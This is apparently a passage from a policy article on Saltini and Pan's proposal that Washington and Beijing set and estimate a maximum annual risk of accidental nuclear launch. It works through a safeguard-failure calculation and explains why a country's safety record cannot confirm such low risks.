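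Saltini and Pan would test the whole system, including the people in it. They suggest that Washington and Beijing agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example one in 10 million a year, and estimate the actual risk with methods from civil nuclear safety. Engineers would list each event that could start an accident and multiply its frequency by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose software produces convincing false data once in ten years, backup systems miss it one time in 100, operators miss it one time in ten, and leaders then retaliate one time in 100. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a million a year, which is ten times the limit. If automation bias led operators to miss half the errors, the risk would be five times as high.

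This method usefully counts a human who approves everything as a failed safeguard. But an outsider could not confirm its result from a country's safety record. After n years without an accident, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that the annual risk is below about 3/n. China has had nuclear weapons for 62 years without an accidental launch, so the limit is roughly one in 20. It would take 30 million accident-free years to show with the same confidence that the annual risk was below one in 10 million.

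Each government would therefore have to rely on the other's estimates, based on failure rates that neither would want to share. Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.
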